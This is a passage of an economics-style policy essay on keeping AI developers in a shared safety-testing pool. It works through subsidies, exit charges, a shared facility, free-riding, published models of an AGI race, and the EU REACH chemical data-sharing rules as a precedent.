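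A price increase can fund the subsidy that accompanies it. In another of Qi's examples, four jobs share machines that cost 9.5 each to start. The full group uses two machines, so raising the price to 10 brings in 1, which is exactly the subsidy the group needs. The equivalent for AI developers would be a $2 million levy on every separate testing programme, which the full pool would get back. Two developers sharing a programme would pay $44 million, or $22 million each. All three would pay $66 million after the refund, which is also $22 million each, so no pair would gain by leaving. But a levy on safety testing is a strange policy for a safety regulator, because a developer outside the pool could avoid it by not testing.

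### Replacing the agreements with a shared facility

The regulator can also change the actual cost of cooperation. Suppose the developers stop making pairwise agreements and use one secure facility, where independent staff run the tests and keep each company's secrets from the others. Suppose also that the facility costs $4 million a year for each developer that uses it, and that one testing programme still costs $30 million.

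| Developers testing together | Separate cost ($ million) | Joint cost ($ million) | Surplus ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 60 | 30 + 8 = 38 | 22 |
| Three | 90 | 30 + 12 = 42 | 48 |

The three pairs' surpluses add up to $66 million, which is below the limit of $96 million (twice the full pool's surplus), so the core is non-empty. An equal split gives each developer $16 million, so any two developers get $32 million in the pool and could save only $22 million by leaving. This holds even if the regulator lets a breakaway pair keep using the facility at the same price.

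In the table, the members pay the facility's $12 million annual cost themselves. If the public paid all of it, the members would save $60 million together and a pair would save $30 million. The core would still be non-empty, but taxpayers would be giving the developers $12 million a year that the pool doesn't need. If taxpayers instead paid $2 million for each developer, the full pool would save $54 million, at a public cost of $6 million, and a pair would save $26 million.

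The members could pay up to $11 million per developer for the facility, the same limit we found for a central evaluator. They would therefore stay in the pool even if the $4 million estimate were far too low, perhaps because a building containing every company's secrets needed extra guards and computers.

Even if the facility saves this much, the developers may not build it without help, because someone has to pay for the building before anyone has promised to use it, and each developer may refuse to put its unreleased models in a rival's building. A regulator could provide a neutral site, lend the money and recover it through the fees. The public would then lose money only if too few developers used the facility.

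### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the remedies for A, B and C. A pair "loses" the amount by which the regulator's rule reduces the $18 million the pair could have saved by leaving.

| Remedy | Public cost if everyone stays ($ million a year) | What a departing pair loses ($ million a year) | The pool's savings, including any subsidy ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 3 | 0 | 27 |
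| Exit charge | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| Half of each | 1.5 | 1 | 25.5 |
| Ban on B and C cooperating without A | 0 | 18 for B and C, 0 for the others | 24 |
| Facility, members pay | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Facility, public pays | 12 | 0 | 60 |

The subsidy and the facility are the least coercive options, because under either one every group of developers gets at least as much in the pool as it could have saved outside it if the regulator had done nothing. Under the exit charge, a pair stays only because the regulator has made leaving worse. The same is true under the full-tax rule, but the exit charge is a much milder penalty. The ban is harsher and falls entirely on two developers, who may reasonably ask why A should be the one in the middle.

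To set the subsidy or the exit charge, the regulator has to estimate what the smaller groups could save, including groups that have never worked together. If its surplus estimates could be wrong by 10% in either direction, the regulator would need a subsidy of $8.1 million or a charge of $5.4 million to be sure of keeping the full pool together. If the subsidy is too high, the public overpays every year, whereas nobody pays an excessive charge as long as everyone stays. If the subsidy is too low, the pool may break up, but the regulator then pays no subsidy.

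Under the ban, the regulator doesn't have to estimate B and C's savings, but it does have to find out whether they are cooperating. To approve the facility, the regulator only has to know whether it would cost less than about $11 million per developer. That limit depends on the estimated costs of the testing programme and the agreements, but builders and security firms can quote a price for the facility itself, whereas nobody can quote a figure for the savings of a group that doesn't exist.

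A regulator should therefore get a price for the facility first. If it is too expensive, or if the developers won't send their models there, the choice between a subsidy and a charge depends largely on the regulator's powers and budget. A voluntary standards body can't fine a company for leaving, but it can offer each member something worth $1 million a year, such as free use of its evaluators, and withdraw the offer from all of them if any member leaves. A government agency with legal powers and a small budget could begin with a modest charge and cover the rest with a subsidy.

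## Correcting for competition and free-riding

The shared facility looked like the best remedy for A, B and C because it made the core non-empty without a subsidy or a charge. But that result depends on the assumption that a coalition's surplus depends only on its own members, which Yazdanpanah and colleagues make for factories. It is reasonable there, since two firms that exchange steam save the same amount whether or not two other firms start exchanging sludge. Developers affect one another much more, because a developer can save money by copying tests that its rivals publish and lose customers when a rival finishes testing first. These effects, which economists call externalities, can make a developer want to leave a pool even if the pool passes the Bondareva–Shapley test.

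### Surpluses that depend on how the others group together

A partition divides all the developers into separate groups. Three developers have five partitions: all together, all separate, or any of the three pairs with the third developer alone. In a partition function game, a coalition's surplus can depend on how the other developers are grouped. The surplus of coalition S in partition P is written v(S; P). In *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, Chander and Tulkens (2006) name a 1963 paper by Thrall and Lucas as an early source on these games.

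With ten developers, a regulator would have to estimate 562,595 surpluses in a partition function game, compared with 1,023 in an ordinary game. The regulator therefore has to concentrate on the few partitions that an exit would probably lead to.

In the facility example, one testing programme costs $30 million and each user pays a $4 million fee. Suppose the pool publishes its tests and results so that the public can check them. A developer that leaves can then copy this material and spend only $10 million adapting and running the tests, which saves it $20 million.

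| Who tests together | A saves ($ million) | B saves ($ million) | C saves ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 20 | 11 | 11 | 42 |
| All three | 16 | 16 | 16 | 48 |

The ordinary core is still non-empty, but each of the three developers would rather be in A's position in the second row. If A leaves, it gains $4 million, while B and C lose $5 million each. Dividing the savings differently can't solve this, because the three developers would each need at least $20 million to stay, or $60 million in total, but the pool saves only $48 million.

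The ordinary test does not detect the problem because it assigns a lone developer a surplus of zero whatever the others do. Zero is correct only if B and C stop sharing tests after A leaves.

### What the others do after an exit

*The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (Chander and Tulkens, 1997) addresses the same difficulty among countries that pollute one another. The welfare of countries that leave an agreement depends on how much the others pollute. Earlier researchers often assumed that the others would do whatever hurt the leavers most. Almost no country would leave under that threat, and Karl-Göran Mäler found in a study of acid rain that the core then contained every efficient outcome, so it could not help choose among them.

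Chander and Tulkens assume instead that the remaining countries stop cooperating and each does what is best for itself. They prove that the resulting core, which they call the gamma-core, is never empty in their model. Their proof constructs a plan for cutting pollution, with payments between countries, that no group would gain by leaving. Under the same assumption, B and C split up once A leaves the facility. A then has nothing to copy and saves nothing, so it prefers its $16 million in the pool.

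A test designed for cartels gives the opposite answer. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, assume that when one firm leaves a cartel, the others stay together and adjust their prices. A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. For a testing pool with k members, the two conditions are:

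saving inside a pool of k ≥ saving outside a pool of k − 1

saving outside a pool of k ≥ saving inside a pool of k + 1

The full pool of A, B and C fails the first condition, because A would get $16 million inside it and $20 million outside. The pair of B and C passes both conditions. B would lose its $11 million by leaving, since A publishes no tests for it to copy, and A would drop from $20 million to $16 million by joining. The test therefore predicts a pool of two with one free-rider. Each developer has a reason to hold out, hoping the other two will go ahead without it.

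Which prediction is right depends on whether B and C would split up. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the threat to split up isn't credible, because the remaining members would hurt themselves by carrying it out. Chander and Tulkens replied in 2006 that farsighted members would accept a loss now to bring the leaver back, but they conceded that tolerating an exit can be rational if the leaver is unimportant.

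In the example, B and C would each lose $11 million by testing separately for a year. If this persuaded A to return, B and C would then each gain $5 million a year, so they would need a little over two years to recover their losses. Frontier models change a great deal in that time. A regulator would also be unhappy to see two developers give up joint testing just to punish a third.

B and C could instead threaten to stop publishing but keep sharing the facility, which would cost them less. If they did, A would save nothing, while B and C would each keep their $11 million. This threat is much more credible, but carrying it out would deprive the public and independent researchers of the results.

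A cautious regulator should assume that the other developers stay together after an exit. When outsiders benefit from the pool's work, a lone leaver does best if the pool survives, so a pool that can withstand an exit under this assumption can also withstand one that would break it up. Chander and Tulkens acknowledged in their 1997 paper that a coalition generally does better if the players outside it form groups, and that their own assumption, that those players split up, makes leavers somewhat pessimistic.

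### How large a pool can survive free-riding

In the cartel studied by d'Aspremont and colleagues, members restrict their output to keep the price up. Outsiders sell at the same price without restricting theirs, so they always earn more than members. But each departure lowers the price, and a member that leaves a small cartel may lose more from the lower price than it gains from selling more. D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable cartel always exists if the number of firms is finite. Their proof starts with one firm and adds firms until the next one would not gain by joining.

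In the paper's numerical example, the stable cartel has exactly three members whenever the industry has at least four firms. With four firms, the formulas give each member a profit of 0.145 and the outsider 0.169. A member that left would earn only 0.142, because the price would fall.

The same number appears in the theory of environmental treaties. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reports that at most three countries join when benefits and costs take a standard simple form. We can derive the result for developers that publish their tests. Suppose that each unit of testing is worth 1 to every developer, and that a developer doing q units pays ½q². A developer outside the pool considers only its own benefit and does one unit. Members of a pool of m consider one another's benefits too, so each does m units. With n developers in all, the net benefits are:

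for a member of a pool of m: m²/2 − m + n

for a developer that leaves it: (m − 1)² + n − m + ½

A member has no reason to leave if it gets at least as much by staying as it would by leaving while the others stay together. This condition simplifies to (m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0, so no pool with more than three members meets it. With six developers, each would get 18 in the full pool. A lone leaver would get 25.5 if the others stayed together, but only 5.5 if they split up.

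Treaty theory therefore predicts that agreements among large groups will achieve little. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no outside authority can enforce, first as a single decision to join and then as repeated dealings. In both models, treaties can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation when many countries share the resource. There are few frontier developers, but a limit of three members would still leave out half of a group of six.

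The facility is more promising for larger pools. Each of n members saves $(30 − 30/n − 4) million, while an outsider saves $20 million by copying, so members save more than an outsider when the pool has more than five members.

| Members of the pool | Each member saves ($ million) | An outsider saves ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 21 | 20 |

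With six developers, none gains by leaving the full pool. But a pool that starts with two members will stay at two, because a third developer would lose $4 million by joining. The regulator could avoid this with an agreement that takes effect only when at least five developers have signed.

The two models differ because treaty members do more as their group grows, which gives outsiders more to copy, while the facility's members keep sharing the same $30 million programme. The facility model fits better if developers use a pool only to save money. If the regulator wants them to spend the savings on harder tests and publish those too, the treaty model becomes more relevant and free-riding becomes more tempting.

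Harstad describes two other ways to attract members. A shallow agreement, which demands less of each member, may keep more of them. A small group can also sign only short agreements until others join. Short agreements discourage investment, because members expect to renegotiate soon and fear that the others will take advantage of what they have built. Outsiders then gain less by free-riding on the group's work. A testing pool that took the second approach would put off its most expensive shared tests until every developer had joined.

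### Charging the developer that leaves

In the pool of three, a developer saves $20 million by leaving alone and $16 million by staying, so a $4 million charge on a lone leaver would make the two equal. A subsidy would have to total at least $12 million a year, because each of the three developers needs another $4 million.

The charge should apply to any frontier developer outside the pool, whether it left or never joined. Otherwise a developer could avoid the charge by refusing to join.

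The rule designed for industrial symbiosis would charge the wrong companies. Because it exempts single firms and taxes away all of a smaller pool's savings, A would pay nothing, while B and C would lose their entire $22 million. If B and C then stopped cooperating, A would lose its free tests. The rule might therefore deter A from leaving, but only because the remaining pool would break up. A regulator should instead charge only the developer that leaves.

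The pool could also publish less. Suppose published material saves an outsider a fraction p of the programme's $30 million cost. Nobody wants to leave the pool of three if 30p ≤ 16, so that pool can publish material that saves an outsider up to about 53% of the cost. A pool of six could go up to 70%. The members could publish results and methods but keep the test questions private, which would also make it harder for developers to train models on them. Where publication is important for public trust, though, the charge is the better remedy.

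### Leaving to release sooner

Testing takes time as well as money. Suppose that A can release its next model a month earlier by leaving the pool and testing less, and that the early release takes $5 million in profit from each of its rivals. A's gain from being outside rises from $20 million to $30 million, and B and C have $6 million each instead of $11 million. The total is still $42 million, because the early release only moves profit from B and C to A. But the charge needed to keep A in the pool rises from $4 million to $14 million.

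A regulator who looked only at testing budgets would miss the extra $10 million. Shared findings can raise the necessary charge further. If the pool's reports on A's model help B and C improve theirs, and A loses another $6 million in sales as a result, staying is worth only $10 million to A and the charge rises to $20 million. An evaluator would reduce this loss by keeping detailed findings from rivals.

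*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such incentives can affect safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

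Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By reducing s by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. So precautions fall when there are more teams or more enmity, and they rise when skill matters more than cutting corners, which is what a high μ means.

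Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Six teams, e = 1 | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

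More information generally makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

A testing pool could therefore increase the danger by showing developers how capable their rivals' models are. In the table, the risk with three hostile teams rises from 50% to 53% when they learn one another's capabilities. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology and running joint projects could reduce enmity. If working together halved enmity, the risk would be 32% even with full information. A pool can also require a minimum level of testing, which the teams in the model cannot do. To limit what rivals learn, an independent evaluator could tell members whether a model had passed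 but keep its capability scores private.

### When a shared catastrophe doesn't deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and π the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, both players lose D, whichever of them deployed it. The follower gets a share S of the value if all goes well. The expected payoffs are:

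leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player rushes to deploy as soon as leading is worth more than following. The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the race begins when V reaches

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

In an invented example, I is $10 billion, π is 90%, D is $500 billion and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. Players deploy once V reaches about $11 billion, but the leader's expected payoff is negative until V reaches $67 billion. Tan calls the interval between these values the "suicide region." Doubling the damage from a catastrophe, D, to $1,000 billion raises the upper limit to $122 billion but doesn't discourage anyone from deploying, because the lower limit stays the same.

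The result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway at the same risk. If both could wait, they would avoid the catastrophe, so its size would matter. Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can be stable before a race begins if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's model starts after the race has begun. A regulator therefore has more to gain from forming a pool early, while each developer can still make its restraint conditional on the others' restraint.

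Believing that a rival's AGI would be less safe can make a player more willing to race. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 90% and its rival's with probability 88%. By deploying first, it expects to reduce the risk of losing $500 billion by two percentage points, which is worth $10 billion. This covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would race for an AGI of any positive value. Testing both companies' models under the same conditions could correct such a belief if it is false. That may be one of a pool's most valuable effects, even though it doesn't reduce anyone's testing costs.

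Tan proposes making the leader liable for an unsafe deployment or giving the follower a share of the winnings. Both measures are meant to delay deployment until the players' combined expected payoff is positive, which happens in the example when V reaches $122 billion. A follower's share of about 45% would achieve this, as would a liability of 2D, or $1,000 billion. Tan admits that nobody could post 2D as a bond if D stands for global ruin.

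The required bond may be smaller, because Tan's formula makes the leader pay only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, while the text describes a bond that the leader forfeits for any deployment without a safety certificate. If forfeiture is certain, a bond of 2(1 − π)D is enough, which is $100 billion in the example. Even so, charges of a few million dollars would hardly affect a race for a prize this large, though they can offset what a developer saves on testing.

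Tan also considers monitoring, which a testing pool would partly provide. A leader that learns its rival is far behind can take its time, but a developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a way to share the winnings.

### A matchmaker that charges for cooperation

Tan's remedies need an authority with the power to impose them. Kapelko (2026) tries to avoid that need in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. A matchmaker would help developers share computing power, data and some design discoveries, charge them a fee for each deal, and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others. Here, the harm is that cooperating developers reach AGI sooner, with less time for safety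 research.

If a deal multiplies two developers' combined value by k, they gain (k − 1)(V₁ + V₂). They will use the matchmaker if its fee is less than this gain and less than the cost of arranging the deal themselves. After one deal, the partners might arrange later ones without the matchmaker to save the fee. Kapelko argues that the threat of exclusion from future deals would stop them, particularly in a small industry where everyone would find out.

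The correct fee is

r = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

where λ is the rate at which research improves safety, τ is the research time before deployment, and μ is now the growth rate of the AGI's value. The last factor estimates how much sooner deployment comes because of the deal. The first, λe^(−λτ), is the safety lost for each year of research given up, and D turns the added risk into money.

Kapelko treats it as a working hypothesis that developers with large projects would gain much more than any reasonable fee. The formulas give some reason for doubt. Both the gain and the fee are proportional to k − 1, so the size of the deal makes no difference to whether the developers can afford it. They gain from a deal only if

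V₁ + V₂ > 2λe^(−λτ)D/μ

If D stays at $500 billion and π at 90%, and λ and μ are both 0.5 a year, the right side comes to $100 billion. Developers whose projects were worth less than that in total would refuse to pay the correct fee. The limit rises with D, so a voluntary matchmaker has the most trouble charging enough when the potential catastrophe is worst.

The fee can also backfire, because some alignment research makes AI more capable as well as safer. Kapelko uses ρ for the degree to which the funded work overlaps with capabilities research, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. The fund can win its race against dangerous deployment only if ρ is below

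τΓα / (τΓα + L*κ)

Here α measures how well money improves safety research, and κ measures how much the overlap speeds up capabilities. Γ measures how far V still has to grow before players would deploy, and L* measures how much safety progress is needed to close the suicide region. If τΓα and L*κ are equal, for instance, the limit is one half. Above the limit, arranging more deals can't make the scheme work.

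That theorem uses a simplified formula for safety, which applies the current rate of learning to the whole research period. Under Kapelko's stricter formula, any overlap makes a very large fund counterproductive. Once the fund is large, quadrupling the number of deals would roughly halve the time needed to make AGI safe enough but cut the time until dangerous deployment to about a quarter.

The proof that the suicide region closes also requires the follower to get some share of the winnings. With a 5% share and the figures above, the region closes only when the probability of safety reaches about 99.9%. If the winner takes everything, the region never quite closes.

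Sharing safety tests should speed up AI development less than sharing computing power and data would, so a testing pool would probably need a much lower fee. Kapelko's warning about overlap still applies if the regulator spends exit charges on safety research. Kapelko suggests measuring how closely each project's results track general capabilities and funding only projects that score below a set limit. Tests of a developer's safeguards might qualify more easily than methods that also help train better models.

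### Developers' savings and the public's safety

The surpluses for A, B and C leave out the public's benefit from safer models. The regulator should count that benefit when deciding whether a pool is worth keeping, but not when checking whether developers will stay.

Suppose that the full pool's tests prevent $100 million a year in expected harm to the public, but would prevent only $70 million if A left and copied the others' work. A's exit would then cost the public $30 million a year and the developers together $6 million. Preventing it is therefore worth up to $36 million a year, and the necessary subsidy is only $12 million. The regulator can't count the $100 million as part of the pool's $48 million surplus, however, because the developers don't receive the public's benefit and can't divide it. Including it would make the pool appear to have about $49 million for each developer, far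 more than the $20 million that A could save by leaving, when A would still get only $16 million.

Even Tan's measure of the social good includes only the two players' losses. If the rest of the world would lose another $5,000 billion in a catastrophe, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile rises from $122 billion to about $678 billion.

A pool can be worth having even if it saves the developers no money. If joint testing cost them $10 million a year more than testing separately but prevented $50 million in harm to the public, the regulator would have good reason to pay for it. But a pool that saved $48 million by replacing several different tests with one weak test could leave the public worse off, and a subsidy or exit charge that kept developers in it would prolong the harm.

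## What happened when chemical firms had to share safety tests

Nobody has yet run a compulsory testing pool for AI developers. The closest precedent is the European chemical industry, where competitors have had to share safety tests under an EU regulation called REACH, which took effect on June 1, 2007. Article 5 of the law, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), is headed "No data, no market." With some exceptions, a company that makes or imports at least a ton of a substance a year can't sell it in the EU until it has registered safety data with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

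### How the sharing works

Firms that planned to register the same existing substance had to join a substance information exchange forum, or SIEF. Béal and Deschamps explain that the members could choose their own legal form and organization, but they had to answer one another's requests for information and work out together which tests were missing. One firm, the lead registrant, then submitted the shared data. The others referred to its submission and added details of their own production and use.

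The rules are strictest for tests on vertebrate animals, because REACH is also meant to reduce animal testing. Under *Objectives and general rules* (2015), a version of the chapters on sharing, a firm that needs such a test must ask for an existing one and may not repeat it. The owner has a month to prove what the test cost. Both sides must make every effort to agree on a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory price, and if they fail, they split the cost equally. An owner that refuses to share an animal test can't register its own substance until it shares the test. If the test didn't use animals, an owner that refuses faces a penalty, but the other firms must proceed as if the test didn't exist. When the members need a new test, one firm runs it for all of them, and ECHA chooses the firm if they can't agree on one.

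A firm that wants to register a substance others have already registered asks ECHA who holds the data and negotiates with them. If the talks fail, ECHA can let the newcomer use the data once the newcomer proves that it has paid a share of the cost. The data's owner can claim an equal share in a national court. The owner can also ask for the newcomer's waiting period to be extended by four months, which lengthens the owner's head start in the market. Twelve years after a firm submits a study, other manufacturers and importers may use the study's summary for their own registrations.

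A firm can opt out of the joint submission if taking part would cost too much or reveal confidential information. It then submits its own data, but it stays in the SIEF and still has to share whatever isn't confidential. This exit is much more limited than the one we considered for AI developers, who could leave and take their tests with them.

### Formulas for compensation

REACH requires a fair price but doesn't say how to calculate one, apart from the equal split that applies when negotiations fail. Dehez and Tellone looked for a formula. Their data games are stable even if no firm compensates another, so compensation is needed only for fairness, for instance when one firm has paid for most of the tests.

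In the main example, four firms need four tests, which would cost 6, 4, 10 and 12 to replace. The total is 32, or 8 per firm. Each firm pays 8 minus the replacement cost of the tests it already owns, or receives money if the result is negative.

| Firm | Cost of the tests it owns | Cost of completing the set alone | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32 | Pays 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 26 | Pays 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 28 | Pays 4 |
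| 4 | 10 + 12 = 22 | 10 | Receives 14 |

Every firm ends up 24 better off than it would be alone. For example, firm 1 pays 8 instead of 32, and firm 4 receives 14 instead of paying 10. These payments follow the Shapley value and are in the core. Splitting each test's cost equally gives the same payments, so REACH's default rule matches the Shapley value when every test has one owner and every firm needs all the tests.

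The two approaches diverge when two firms own the same test. Suppose that firm 3 also owns the test that costs 6. Under the Shapley value, each firm still contributes a quarter of every test's cost to a common fund, and the owners of a test divide the money for it equally. In symbols, firm i pays

y(i) = D/n − Σ d(h)/t(h)

where D is the cost of the full set, d(h) is the cost of test h, t(h) is the number of firms that own it, and the sum runs over the tests that firm i owns. Firms 2 and 3 each get credit for 3 instead of 6.

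In the core, no firm is paid for a test that two firms own. If we consider that test by itself, any three of the four firms include at least one owner, so they already have the test and would refuse any division that gave the fourth firm money. No firm can therefore receive anything, and since the payments have to add up to zero, no firm can pay anything either. Béal and Deschamps explain the same result through price competition. Two owners of the same test would undercut each other to win customers, and because a copy costs nothing to make, the price would fall to zero.

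The nucleolus, the division in the core that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, follows this logic. In data games, it splits only the cost of tests that have a single owner.

| Firm | Cost of the tests it owns | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pays 8 | Pays 6.5 |
| 2 | 6 | Pays 5 | Pays 6.5 |
| 3 | 6 + 4 = 10 | Pays 1 | Pays 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 + 12 = 22 | Receives 14 | Receives 15.5 |

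Under the nucleolus, firm 2 pays as much as firm 1, which never ran a test. In a later version of their paper, Dehez and Tellone judged the nucleolus less suitable for data sharing than the Shapley value.

The Shapley payments in this table are still in the core for all four tests together, because firm 4 could claim up to 22 for the tests only it owns. But Shapley payments can fall outside the core. Suppose firm 4 owns all four tests, firm 3 owns all but the one that costs 12, and firm 2 owns only the one that costs 6. Under the Shapley value, firm 1 pays 8 and firm 2 pays 6, while firm 3 receives 1 and firm 4 receives 13. Firms 1, 2 and 4 already have all four tests between them, so they could drop firm 3 and save the 1 it receives.

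A regulator has to choose between two reasonable principles that Béal and Deschamps consider. Under the first, removing a test that several firms own doesn't change the payments. Under the second, the price to a buyer doesn't depend on how many firms own the test. If the payments must also balance, firms with the same tests must pay the same, and the firms can price tests one at a time, then the only scheme that satisfies both principles pays no compensation. An AI regulator that wants a variety of tests has a reason to prefer the Shapley value. Under the nucleolus, a developer that built its own version of a rival's virology test could leave both developers without compensation for it, if the pool treated the two versions as the same test.

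Neither formula removes the need to agree on costs, which Dehez and Tellone consider the hardest part. An owner gains by exaggerating what its tests are worth. The formulas use the cost of replacing a test today, while REACH starts from what the owner spent. They also assume that every firm needs every test, although under REACH a firm has to help pay only for the data it must submit. If firm 1 in the original example needed only the tests that cost 6 and 4, its equal share would be 2.5 instead of 8, and firm 4 would receive about 12.2 instead of 14. When Béal and Deschamps wrote in 2014, there were no data on which formulas the SIEFs used.

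### Registrations and costs

Firms submitted 27,418 complete registration dossiers on 5,346 substances for the first deadline, in 2010, according to the European Commission's *Annex 4 Implementation state of play* (2018), part of an official review. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists another 32,515 registrations, covering 10,708 substances, for the final deadline in 2018. The Commission reports that in more than 97% of cases, registrants used data sharing and joint submission to meet the requirements and avoid unnecessary animal tests.

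The Commission had forecast that compliance would cost about €1.15 billion for the 2010 deadline, but an industry survey put the figure at €2.1 billion, with a range from €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion. Part of the gap came from payments for access to existing tests, which are a cost to one firm and income to another. The Commission had also assumed that joint registration would be voluntary, so it underestimated the administrative costs of running the SIEFs and preparing joint dossiers. A regulator planning an AI testing pool could easily underestimate its administrative costs too.

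For the 2013 deadline, the average cost was about €153,000 per substance and €66,000 per registrant. We can't calculate the surplus from these averages, because nobody recorded what the same firms would have spent on testing separately.

Keeping firms in a pool does not ensure that they test enough. The chemical firms' shared dossiers were often poor. In 2016 ECHA evaluated 156 dossiers on high-priority substances and made 805 requests for standard information in its draft decisions. The firms also ran far fewer tests than expected. A 2003 study had predicted 2,135 animal tests for reproductive toxicity, but by March 2016 firms had submitted only 73, along with 183 proposals for more. That spared many animals, but the Commission acknowledged that it also produced less information about hazards than expected.

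Free-riding was a problem inside the groups as well. In the Commission's public consultation, 41 respondents, most of them companies, complained that some firms left others to prepare the joint submission and, even more often, to update it. By May 2016, about 64% of the registrations made since 2008 had never been updated, although ECHA had not worked out how many needed to be. ECHA also noticed that firms were increasingly reluctant to serve as lead registrant. These problems are worrying for AI because a testing pool would have to keep replacing its tests.

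### Quarrels over price

A firm usually joins an existing registration by buying a letter of access, which allows it to rely on the shared data. Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions* lists the most common complaints in the first 25 REACH decisions, including unclear cost breakdowns, prices not adjusted for how much of the chemical a firm handled, and unjustified annual increases. In September 2016, for example, ECHA sided with a firm that had complained of an unjustified price rise and the lack of a refund when other firms joined.

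Few of these quarrels became formal disputes. The Commission counted 61 by January 2017, and an earlier count of 46 was less than 1% of joint submissions. But some disputes involved groups of more than 70 companies, and ECHA's helpdesk received almost 1,000 questions about managing SIEFs before the 2013 deadline. A small importer might pay an inflated price, or stop selling the chemical, to avoid a fight with the lead registrant. The number of disputes therefore probably understates the number of firms that felt overcharged.

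ECHA mainly judges how the two sides negotiated. In a case described in Burges Salmon's *What is fair in the context of data and cost sharing*, importers repeatedly asked a company called REACH & Colours for the titles and authors of the studies it wanted them to pay for. The company didn't provide them or answer questions about its administrative costs and surcharges, so ECHA gave the importers permission to use four studies. In another case, ECHA rejected a firm's applications because the firm hadn't made every effort to reach an agreement. That decision came more than five months after the firm applied.

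Between 2019 and 2022, ECHA listed 23 decisions, of which 19 favored the firm seeking access. Eight of those 19 cases ended without final permission because the firm didn't prove that it had paid or the dispute was withdrawn. The agency prefers a private deal even after it rules. In one decision, ECHA (2017) reminded both sides that they could still reach a voluntary agreement and urged them to keep negotiating.

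Other firms ignored the joint registration. In 2016 about 700 individual registrations broke the rules on joint submission, and for some substances rival groups had made separate joint submissions. ECHA changed its software so that a firm could no longer register alone when a joint registration existed. It also wrote to the firms in 157 priority cases, giving them six months to join the others or file a dispute. Firms that did neither would lose their registration numbers and could no longer sell the substance in the EU.

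### The 2016 rules and later changes

The European Commission conceded in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) that data sharing had fallen short of expectations and that small and medium-sized firms had suffered most. The new rules require every sharing agreement to list the cost of each piece of data and justify the administrative costs. Members must keep annual records for at least 12 years. If they can't agree on how to share the costs, each pays an equal share of what its own participation requires.

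The agreement must also provide refunds to existing members when new firms join. If three firms have each paid 10 for tests that cost 30 in total, and a fourth firm needs all the tests, then under an equal split the newcomer pays 7.5 and each of the others gets 2.5 back. Without refunds, the early members could charge every newcomer the original price and make a profit.

After about a year, companies told the Commission that the rules had made costs more transparent, especially for smaller firms, though a few existing registrants complained about the extra work of itemizing them. The Commission thought it was too early to evaluate the rules fully.

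The SIEFs formally ended on June 1, 2018. ECHA had asked the European Commission to consider keeping them, or something similar, because firms would still have to update their dossiers and share new studies. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1692* (2019), the Commission confirmed that the duty to share continues and allowed firms to use informal platforms instead. Since the end of 2019, the procedure for newcomers has applied to all substances.

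The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission dropped its plan for a larger reform of the law during its current term. Inspectors in 29 countries had recently found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, so the threat of exclusion from the market is weaker at the border than the law implies. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026) reports that ECHA still sees difficulties with opt-outs and with what happens when the protection of older data expires.

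### Compensation in US pesticide law

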